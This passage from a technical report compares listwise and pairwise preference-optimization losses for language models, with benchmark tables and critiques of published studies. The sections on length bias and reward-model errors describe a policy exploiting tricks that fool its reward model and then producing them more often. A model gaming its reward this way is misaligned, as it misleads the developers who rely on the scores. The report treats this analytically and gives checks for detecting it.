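| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

For the smaller model, almost all of NCA's advantage over DPO came from three sets of mathematics word problems. The results on code were mixed. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, DPO lowered the larger model's score from 61.0 to 47.6, while NCA raised it to 62.8. DPO raised the smaller model's score from 28.1 to 31.7, while NCA lowered it to 26.8.

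During these runs, the chosen responses became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, because in reasoning data the chosen response is often a correct solution and good alternatives are scarce. They expect DPO to be adequate for general instruction-following, where many different answers are acceptable. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the whole loss. DPO with an added supervised term would have been a more direct test.

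### Near-identical candidates

Samples from one policy often differ by only a few words. Suppose the set in the running example also contains A′, which is identical to A except that one word is replaced by a synonym, and which has the same reward of 2. The table shows the first pushes in multiples of β.

| Loss | A | A′ | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft target (α = 1) | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.02 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
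| One-hot target on A | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Plackett–Luce, with A ranked above A′ | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −1.28 |

The one-hot target pushes down A′, the copy of A with one word replaced by a synonym, as hard as it pushes down D. The Plackett–Luce loss raises both A and A′ at first, but it keeps widening the margin between them because no finite margin minimises it. The margin can come only from the replaced word and the tokens after it, since the text before it is identical in both responses and affects their scores equally. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio gap of 20. If the replaced word accounts for the whole gap, the odds between the two synonyms change by a factor of nearly 500 million, and the policy learns a strong but meaningless preference for one of them.

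With a soft target, the best margin between A and A′ is zero if their rewards are equal, but reward models rarely give two texts exactly the same score. If A′ scored 1.8, the best margin would be 0.2 and the odds between the synonyms would change by a factor of 7.4. Copies also lower the target probability of other good answers. Adding A′ lowers B's target from 0.34 to 0.22 and its first push from 0.09 to 0.02, although the best margin between A and B stays the same.

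Exact duplicates are easy to detect because they always have equal scores. If a one-hot target selects one of two identical texts, the loss on that set cannot fall below log 2. The developer can merge exact duplicates before training. For near-copies, the developer can average their rewards and keep one copy, which also frees memory for a more informative candidate.

Token overlap identifies near-copies but may miss the pairs that cause likelihood displacement, since edit distance didn't predict displacement. Two refusals, for example, can use different words and still have similar hidden embeddings. Computing CHES scores for a whole set takes only one forward pass per candidate, plus dot products between the K summed embedding vectors. The length-normalised score is safer for filtering because Razin and colleagues found that nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive,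 so the plain score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. Removing pairs with high plain scores would then leave mostly pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

### Wrong or noisy labels

Label noise is hard to see in training metrics because a large policy can fit wrong labels too. The usual sign is that the policy's ranking matches the labels on training sets while agreement on held-out sets stalls or falls. The repeat scoring described earlier for setting α also gives a rough estimate of the noise before training starts.

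For rankings, Wu and colleagues propose a robust version of the Plackett–Luce loss. It assumes that the recorded ranking deserves only 1 − ρ of the probability and that an adversary may put the remaining ρ on whichever ranking hurts most:

L = (1 − ρ) L_PL(recorded ranking) + ρ max L_PL(any ranking)

Sorting the candidates from lowest score to highest gives the ranking with the largest loss, so there is no need to search all K! rankings (40,320 for eight candidates). The Plackett–Luce loss subtracts each score once whatever the order, so only its log-sum terms depend on the ranking. Each log-sum term covers the candidates not yet placed, so the loss is largest when the highest-scoring candidates are placed last.

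With two candidates, the corrected loss depends on whether the policy ranks the responses in the same order as the label. If it does, the loss is DPO with label smoothing at ε = ρ, which at ρ = 0.05 is minimised at a margin of log 19, or 2.94. If it doesn't, the recorded ranking has the higher loss of the two possible rankings, and the loss is ordinary DPO. The correction therefore limits the policy's confidence in labels it has already fitted, but it doesn't discount a label that contradicts the policy's ranking. Like label smoothing, it assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, whether the two responses are nearly tied or far apart.

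Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback with deliberately corrupted rankings. They either swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well the policy's scores ranked held-out responses using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B by the percentage of training rankings that were corrupted.

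| Training labels | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-ties swapped, 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-ties swapped, 100% | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response first, 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response first, 100% | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Across this model and Qwen3-0.6B, the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 beat the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss in all eight noisy conditions, but with ρ = 0.10 it did so in only one. The correction is sensitive to ρ, and most of the gains are small. The robust loss even scored slightly higher with 40% of near-ties swapped than with clean labels, so differences of about 0.01 probably mean little. The clearest gain came when every ranking had the wrong response first. In that case, even the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss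 did better than DPO, because the later choices in a ranking still contain correct information when the first one is wrong.

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) reports much larger improvements under noise. ADPO fits the softmax of (log π_θ − log π_ref)/τ to a soft target, so its listwise form is the cross-entropy loss used throughout this report, with β = 1/τ. In twelve tests with corrupted rewards or labels, the probability that the model gave to the truly best of four items was 12% to 93% higher with ADPO than with a baseline that Wang calls standard DPO.

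Unlike DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it, however, the baseline has no effective reference policy. Wang says that ADPO becomes DPO when the reference policy is uniform and the labels are hard, but a uniform reference policy cancels from the margin, leaving only the difference between the policy's own log-probabilities. In Wang's experiments, the version closest to the original DPO is ADPO with hard pairwise labels. The improvement over that version is much smaller. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the unanchored baselines scored 0.375 with soft labels and 0.418 with hard ones. The version closest to DPO scored 0.675, soft pairwise labels 0.725 and the better of two listwise variants 0.734. Averaged over the twelve tests, the better listwise variant beat the version closest to DPO by about 0.04.

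Those tests provide only modest support for soft labels and lists. They use artificial data and networks with at most about 260,000 parameters, and they include no language models. Wang also trained the reference network briefly on clean data, which may have given the anchored versions information that the baseline lacked. The paper has a single author, and these figures predate its latest revision.

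### Length bias and errors in the reward model

If the policy's answers get longer during training but an independent judge rates them no better, the labels may favour longer answers. A first check is to measure the correlation between reward and length within each candidate set, where all responses share a prompt, because some prompts need longer answers than others.

Picking the best of more candidates amplifies this bias, along with true quality and random errors in the scores. If length accounts for 20% of the variance in reward within a set and everything is normally distributed, the top-scoring response is longer than average by 0.46 standard deviations with four candidates, 0.64 with eight and 0.79 with sixteen.

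Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If 1% of samples contain a trick that the reward model scores above any honest answer, a set of two contains such a sample 2% of the time, a set of eight 8% and a set of sixteen 15%. With a one-hot target or the MaxMin rule, the response with the trick is the chosen one in every such set. A soft target computed from the same rewards also gives it the highest probability. The policy then learns to produce the trick more often, and if responses are sampled afresh each round, the next round contains more of it.

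Wu and colleagues tested larger candidate sets in runs where the policy generated the candidates and a frozen reward model ranked them. Without the robust correction, going from two candidates to four changed little. For Qwen3-0.6B, the reward gain over the starting model rose from 252.5 to 261.5, but the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen response fell from 7.8% to 5.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the reward gain fell from 482.1 to 467.0 and that share fell from 25.0% to 23.8%. The smaller model's result is consistent with exploitation of the reward model, but the changes are too small to establish this.

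Across the 13 trained policies, those with larger reward gains mostly had higher GPT-4 win rates, which is evidence against severe exploitation in this setting. The robust correction gave the best GPT-4 win rates with four candidates (10.5% and 28.9% for the two models), but two candidates did almost as well (10.2% and 27.7%). The best value of ρ also differed between the models, so choosing the best of several runs may explain part of the gain. None of these runs used more than four candidates, and the danger from rare errors grows with larger sets.

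A listwise loss doesn't correct for length by itself. Wang lists length bias among the offsets that the softmax cancels, but the softmax cancels only a constant shared by every candidate in the set, and length differs between candidates. A developer can estimate the average effect of length on reward within sets and subtract it before computing the target. This also removes any real benefit of a longer answer, so it works best when an independent judge has confirmed that the extra length adds nothing. To find other errors, the developer can rescore the top candidates with a second reward model and flag those on which the two models strongly disagree.

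### What to log

A policy can have a positive score margin and still prefer the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, study pairs for which the reference policy favours the rejected response. DPO's gradient weakens once the policy's margin exceeds the reference policy's, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. For example, if the rejected response starts 30 ahead in log-probability and training cuts its lead to 5, the score margin at β = 0.1 is 2.5 and the DPO gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.08, but the policy is still 148 times more likely to write the rejected response. Logging the raw difference in log-probability between the two responses, alongside the score margin, reveals the problem.

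The following quantities take little compute to record on both training and held-out prompts, except the judge's score, which needs new samples from the policy.

| Quantity | Warning sign | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each candidate under the policy | The best candidate falls along with the rest | Fresh samples, to see what has become more likely |
| Score margins and raw log-probability margins | Margins keep growing between near-copies, or scores favour a response that the policy still rarely writes | Duplicates, hard labels and pairs the reference policy ranks wrongly |
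| Entropy of the target | Near 0, or near log K, on most prompts | The scale of the rewards and the choice of α |
| Response length | Sampled answers keep getting longer | Correlation of reward with length within sets |
| Score from an independent judge | Flat or falling while the training reward rises | High-reward samples, for tricks that fool the reward model |

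## When listwise training helps: the evidence

A policy trained on eight candidates per prompt can beat one trained on two for reasons unrelated to the loss. It learned from more responses and labels, each training step took about four times as much computation, and its developers may have tuned it more carefully. A fair test of the loss trains both policies on the same prompts, candidates and labels, with similar computation and tuning.

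The most useful baseline for a listwise loss is DPO on all pairs from the same candidate set. Beating it shows that the loss itself helped, while the gain of all-pairs DPO over DPO on one pair per prompt shows that the extra candidates helped. Comparing a listwise loss only with one-pair DPO mixes the two effects.

All-pairs DPO still uses only the order of the candidates, so a loss that also uses the size of the rewards trains the model on more information. The soft pairwise loss would remove that advantage by turning each difference in reward into a soft label, but the experiments on LiPO, InfoNCA, Multi-Preference Optimization and λ-DPO don't include it.

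### Do the extra candidates help?

Whether listwise training helps depends on which comparisons enter the loss. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, comparing one-pair DPO with two ways of giving DPO all four responses to a prompt, and with their own losses. In MT-bench, GPT-4 grades the model's answers to 80 two-turn questions out of 10. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to an older model's. For the last column, people compared answers to the MT-bench questions.

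| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human wins over one-pair DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | – |
| DPO, best response against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4% |

All-pairs DPO did about as well as one-pair DPO, so adding two more responses per prompt and training on every pair brought almost no benefit. Pairing the best response with each of the others worked better on two of the three measures. All-pairs DPO weights all six pairs equally, though half of them don't contain the best response.

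The human results are less precise than they look. All four percentages are consistent with 160 judgements, one for each of the two turns in the 80 questions. If that is the count, the standard error is about 4 points, and InfoNCA and the best-against-each version of DPO differ by two judgements.

The one-pair row is also labelled Zephyr, the published model from Tunstall and colleagues, so its training set-up may differ from that of the other rows. InfoNCA with two responses is a better-matched baseline, because at the default α its target is almost one-hot and its loss is nearly the same as DPO's. That run scored 7.38 on MT-bench, and using four responses with the same hyperparameters raised the score to 7.63. The AlpacaEval score also rose, as described earlier.

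Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison on UltraFeedback with two models, but the extra responses often made the results worse. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions and a much stronger opponent, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical problems. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
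|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Softmax, one-hot target on the best | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| Multi-Preference Optimization | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

All-pairs DPO and InfoNCA both scored below one-pair DPO in all four columns, even though they used all four scored responses per prompt and one-pair DPO used only two.

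The third and fifth rows differ only in whether the best response alone counts as good, or every response that scores above the prompt's mean. The wider definition raised scores by 1.1 to 3.2 points in all four columns. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that lowering the probability of a good runner-up hurts performance.

Training on sets improves only modestly on one-pair DPO. Multi-Preference Optimization gained 1.8 and 1.5 points over it on AlpacaEval 2, which is close to the standard error of about 1.4 that Gupta and colleagues report for later runs. W-MPO, the weighted version, gained 3.7 and 3.2. On Arena-Hard, neither version beat one-pair DPO by more than half a point.

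Tuning may also have contributed to the gains. Gupta and colleagues call hyperparameters critical for all these methods. Their text gives a learning rate of 3e-7 for all the Mistral baselines, but their settings table lists 4e-7 for the same model. This difference could matter when the gaps are only one or two points.

### More responses or more prompts?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect more responses to each prompt or use more prompts. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on different fractions of the data. Multi-Preference Optimization with four responses to each of 25% of the prompts beat DPO with two responses to each of 50% on length-adjusted win rate. Both policies trained on the same number of responses, so the result favours more responses per prompt, at least with this loss.

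A step with four responses takes longer than a step with two, so the two methods were also compared after equal training time. Multi-Preference Optimization was ahead at every point measured. This rules out extra training computation as the reason the listwise policy won. However, the comparison covers only one model and leaves out the time needed to generate and score the responses.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of candidates in LiPO's experiments on summarising Reddit posts. Most losses, including DPO on all pairs, did better with more than two candidates, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew. DPO on all pairs had the opposite result on UltraFeedback.

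The source of the candidate responses may explain this. LiPO's came from the policy's own starting model and UltraFeedback's came from other models, so many UltraFeedback pairs compare two texts the policy would rarely write. Learning which of those texts is worse may do little to improve the policy's own answers. This is conjecture, since the experiments also differ in their tasks, models and judges.

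### Does a listwise loss beat DPO on all pairs?

LiPO's main experiment is the closest to a fair test of the loss. Every loss used the same eight candidates per prompt and the same labels, and DPO used all the pairs. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with 770 million parameters from T5, an older family of Google language models, on the Reddit summaries and a set of helpfulness dialogues from Anthropic.

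The table gives each policy's win rate, the percentage of its answers that a judge preferred to the answers in the dataset. One judge was the reward model that had supplied the labels, and the other was PaLM 2, a larger Google model that was not used in training.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
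| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The PaLM 2 columns are more informative than the reward model's scores. The reward model labelled the candidates, selected which checkpoint to keep from each run, and graded the result, so a policy that had learned the reward model's mistakes would also score well. On human-labelled validation pairs, the reward model matched the human label only 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

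With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.2 points on summaries and 3.1 on dialogue. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way, so only the lead on dialogue is clear. The intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

Plackett–Luce did not outperform all-pairs DPO in any of these comparisons. Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information, so a large difference would have been surprising. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the Plackett–Luce loss, which enforces the whole order but ignores the size of the labels. However, all-pairs DPO also ignores label sizes, while LiPO-λ uses them.

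A test of LiPO-λ's weights supports the idea that the sizes matter. The LiPO paper replaced the difference in gain, the difference in rank discount, or both with a constant, and the full weight worked best on both tasks. When both factors are constant, the loss is DPO applied to all pairs.

### What human raters preferred

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare models trained with all-pairs DPO, Plackett–Luce and LiPO-λ. For each prompt, three raters read one answer from each model, scored every answer from 1 to 5 and chose the best. Some cases had no preferred answer.

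| Task and policy size | DPO, all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million: chosen as best | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Summaries, 770 million: mean score | 3.63 | 3.67 | 3.80 |
| Dialogue, 770 million: chosen as best | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Dialogue, 770 million: mean score | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| Summaries, 11 billion: chosen as best | 25% | 19% | 27% |
| Summaries, 11 billion: mean score | 3.86 | 3.81 | 3.90 |

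The two-to-one margin for LiPO-λ over DPO in the first row may overstate its advantage, because the format favours a method whose answers differ from the others'. All-pairs DPO and Plackett–Luce learn from the same ranking of the same candidates and scored almost the same throughout. If their answers are similar, they split the votes of raters who like that kind of answer, as near-duplicate candidates do in a softmax preference model. Their combined share on summaries was 35%, against 40% for LiPO-λ.

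On mean scores, which don't have this problem, LiPO-λ has a smaller advantage over DPO, at 0.17 points on summaries and 0.06 on dialogue. With the larger policy, the advantage on summaries fell to 0.04. LiPO-λ still came first every time, but its lead may shrink as the policy gets larger.

LiPO's last experiment used the human rankings in OpenAssistant. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the dataset's best reply, compared with 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for Plackett–Luce. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so the gap between LiPO-λ and DPO amounts to two and a half prompts, counting a tie as half. This gap is too small to show that LiPO-λ helps when the labels are only ranks.

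Zhao and colleagues report that training with their smooth ranking metric beat existing pairwise and listwise methods on their evaluation sets and on AlpacaEval. They also found that losses based on the metric improved ranking accuracy more than losses based on the Bradley–Terry model. Better ranking accuracy is useful if the developer wants to rank responses by the policy's scores. For a chatbot, the quality of newly written answers matters more, and a policy can rank a fixed list well without writing better answers.

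### Why the softmax loss wins in one study and loses in another

The softmax cross-entropy loss did far worse than all-pairs DPO in LiPO's experiments. InfoNCA uses the same formula, but it beat all-pairs DPO on all three of Chen and colleagues' measures. LiPO's target distribution is close to uniform, while InfoNCA's default is almost one-hot.

LiPO's target also puts its largest contrasts in the wrong place. Even if the reward model is certain about every comparison among the eight candidates, the target probabilities fall in equal steps from 15/64 to 1/64. The optimal margin between two neighbours in the ranking is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

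| Neighbours in the ranking | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 | 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal margin | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Under this target, the gap between the two worst candidates is almost eight times the gap between the two best. A policy that reached it would be good at recognising terrible answers but would barely distinguish an excellent answer from a good one. InfoNCA's default target mostly separates the top-rated response from the rest.

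LiPO's softmax result is therefore likely due more to the target than to the loss. Training the same T5 models on the same candidates with a sharper target would test this.

InfoNCA's success is also weak evidence that soft targets help, because its default behaves much like DPO on the best response against each of the others. The two methods also got similar results from the human raters. Chen and colleagues attribute InfoNCA's advantage to its use of all the reward information, but at the default α the target leaves out most of that information.

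InfoNCA lost to one-pair DPO in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. A sharp target doesn't explain this result, but the choice of benchmark partly does. On MT-bench, their Mistral model scored 6.7 with one-pair DPO and 7.0 with InfoNCA, nearly the same gain as the 0.29 that Chen and colleagues found with their Mistral model. The conflict comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which Chen and colleagues didn't use. On the Llama model, InfoNCA was slightly behind on MT-bench as well, at 7.6 against 7.7.

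The older AlpacaEval is also a weak test of trained models because nearly all of them win around 90% of the time, which leaves little room to show an improvement. AlpacaEval 2 uses a stronger opponent and adjusts for length, so it is harder to score well by writing more. If InfoNCA's extra gains on the older benchmarks came partly from longer answers, they would shrink on AlpacaEval 2. Comparing answer lengths in the two sets of experiments would test this.

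The training methods also differed. Chen and colleagues used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, with a learning rate of 5e-6. Gupta and colleagues used learning rates at least ten times smaller. Each team was promoting its own method, and the rival method did worse each time it was a baseline. Neither team had an obvious reason to tune the rival method as carefully as its own.

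### λ-DPO: better multiple-choice scores, with doubts about the baseline

Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and compared λ-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, school science, common sense, truthfulness, pronoun puzzles and mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

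| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.65 | 43.69 | 46.23 | 2.54 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.83 | 36.84 | 39.95 | 3.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.23 | 58.44 | 63.26 | 4.82 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.29 | 60.52 | 61.49 | 0.97 |

These are among the larger gains for a listwise loss, and λ-DPO's target is soft. With α = 1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets only 2.7 times the target probability. But multiple-choice accuracy is an odd way to measure preference training, which mostly changes how a model writes its answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these benchmarks don't capture long conversations, changing preferences or safety.

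The gains also vary between tests. For Llama 3 8B, λ-DPO scored 10.1 points higher than DPO on the science questions and 12.8 higher on the pronoun puzzles. Those two tests account for almost four fifths of its lead. It scored 0.1 higher on the HellaSwag test of common sense and 0.5 lower on general knowledge. The pronoun test has only 273 questions, so 12.8 points is 35 questions. For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 7B, the gain on that test was ten questions.

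A more serious problem is that the table has no row for the models before training, so readers can't tell whether λ-DPO improved them or DPO made them worse. DPO and SimPO use different losses, yet they got the same truthfulness score on both of the smaller models, 26.07 on one and 15.91 on the other. Their general knowledge scores on these models were also within 0.01 points of each other. This may be because neither method changed the models much, in which case the table would mostly be comparing λ-DPO with no preference training.

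The table also has no all-pairs baseline, so the gain could come from the two extra responses rather than from the loss. In addition, the published code divides each log-probability by the length of the response, which standard DPO doesn't do. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of the soft target.

Mixing several criteria, λ-DPO's main innovation, seems to explain little of the gain. Sun and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one criterion at a time and got averages between 45.5 and 45.8. An equal mixture of the four criteria got 46.2 and DPO got 43.7, so a single criterion already gave between 72% and 82% of the improvement. It hardly mattered which one. (They call one of the four criteria fluency, which UltraFeedback doesn't score. They may mean truthfulness.)

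Even the mixture's remaining advantage over the single criteria depends on the pronoun test, where it answered 11 to 13 more of the test's 273 questions correctly. On the other five benchmarks, the mixture averaged 40.5, while each of the single criteria averaged between 40.6 and 40.7. DPO averaged 38.1 on the same five, so most of the lead over DPO remains without the pronoun test.

The scheduler that samples promising weights more often raised the average from 46.2 to 46.8, and nearly all of the gain came from the science questions. The scheduler learns from the benchmark accuracy of earlier runs, so the comparison is fair only if those benchmarks differ from the ones in the final test. Sun and colleagues don't describe a separate set of benchmarks.

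### Candidates from the policy itself

The largest reported gains come from training on the policy's own responses. Gupta and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the Skywork reward model, and used the two best as the accepted set and the two worst as the rejected set. After training on these sets, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.3 and 32.6 for DPO. The gains over DPO were smaller for Mistral 7B Instruct, at 1.4 and 6.4 points.

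However, the Multi-Preference Optimization paper copied its DPO scores from the SimPO paper instead of training those models. The SimPO paper first appeared in May 2024, five months before the paper on the Skywork reward model, so the two sets of policies almost certainly learned from different labels. The training responses also came from separate sampling runs. A better reward model could produce a gain of this size with an ordinary pairwise loss. The same problem affects the comparison with SPPO, a self-play method whose scores were also copied. After three rounds of training, Multi-Preference Optimization led SPPO by 53.8 to 38.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama model.

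Another experiment in the same paper doesn't rely on the borrowed baseline. Gupta and colleagues increased the number of responses per prompt from two to eight for the Llama model, and its AlpacaEval 2 results improved consistently. With two responses, one accepted and one rejected, their loss is DPO, so the two-response run is a pairwise baseline with the same reward model. The experiment shows that training on a set can work better than training on a pair when the policy generates its own candidates. It doesn't show that their loss is better than all-pairs DPO, because the longer lists also contain more data.

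Using the full reward information helped a little here too. With the same candidates and the same division into good and bad, W-MPO raised the Llama model's score from 49.0 to 52.1 and the Mistral model's from 28.2 to 29.5. These differences are at most about two standard errors, but they are in the same direction as those on UltraFeedback's own responses.

GRPO, the main baseline in the reinforcement-learning experiments with LPO, already trains on whole groups of responses, so those experiments don't show whether training on lists works better than training on pairs.

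### What published recipes use

Some developers, such as the LLM-jp team, sample several responses but still train on pairs. Jais 2, a family of Arabic-centred language models described in August 2026, was also trained with pairwise DPO.

These teams may have chosen pairwise DPO without testing listwise losses. Pairwise DPO is familiar, widely available in training software and easy to fit in memory, and the evidence for replacing it is a gain of a few points on benchmarks with small models. A developer who picks the pair with the MaxMin rule also gets some benefit from the extra samples without using a listwise loss.

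### When to use a set and when to use a pair

The case for training on a set is strongest when the developer already has four to eight scored responses per prompt, most of them written by the policy, and the scores show how much better one response is than another. LiPO-λ and W-MPO both use that information and avoid penalising good runners-up as heavily as bad responses. With the same candidates and labels, LiPO-λ beat all-pairs DPO by about one to three points when an AI judged the results. W-MPO's improvement was larger, but all-pairs DPO performed unusually poorly in that comparison. The case is also stronger when prompts are scarce, because extra responses per prompt can partly make up for the shortage.

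When the other responses come from different models, a single well-chosen pair is a better default than all pairs weighted equally. On UltraFeedback, all-pairs DPO never clearly beat one-pair DPO and was sometimes much worse. Pairs are also sufficient when the labels are only ranks. In LiPO's experiments, Plackett–Luce did no better than all-pairs DPO, and LiPO-λ's advantage on human rankings was within the noise.

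The comparisons give little evidence on whether soft targets, the central idea of the listwise cross-entropy, help. LiPO tested a target that was too flat, InfoNCA's default target is almost one-hot, and λ-DPO's results include no all-pairs baseline. A proper test would use the same candidates and rewards to train with the listwise loss at several values of α and with both the hard and the soft pairwise loss over all pairs, tuning each separately and running several random seeds. It should also use a larger policy. The largest policy in these offline comparisons of lists with pairs had 11 billion parameters, and at that size LiPO's advantage over DPO in human evaluation of summaries had nearly disappeared.
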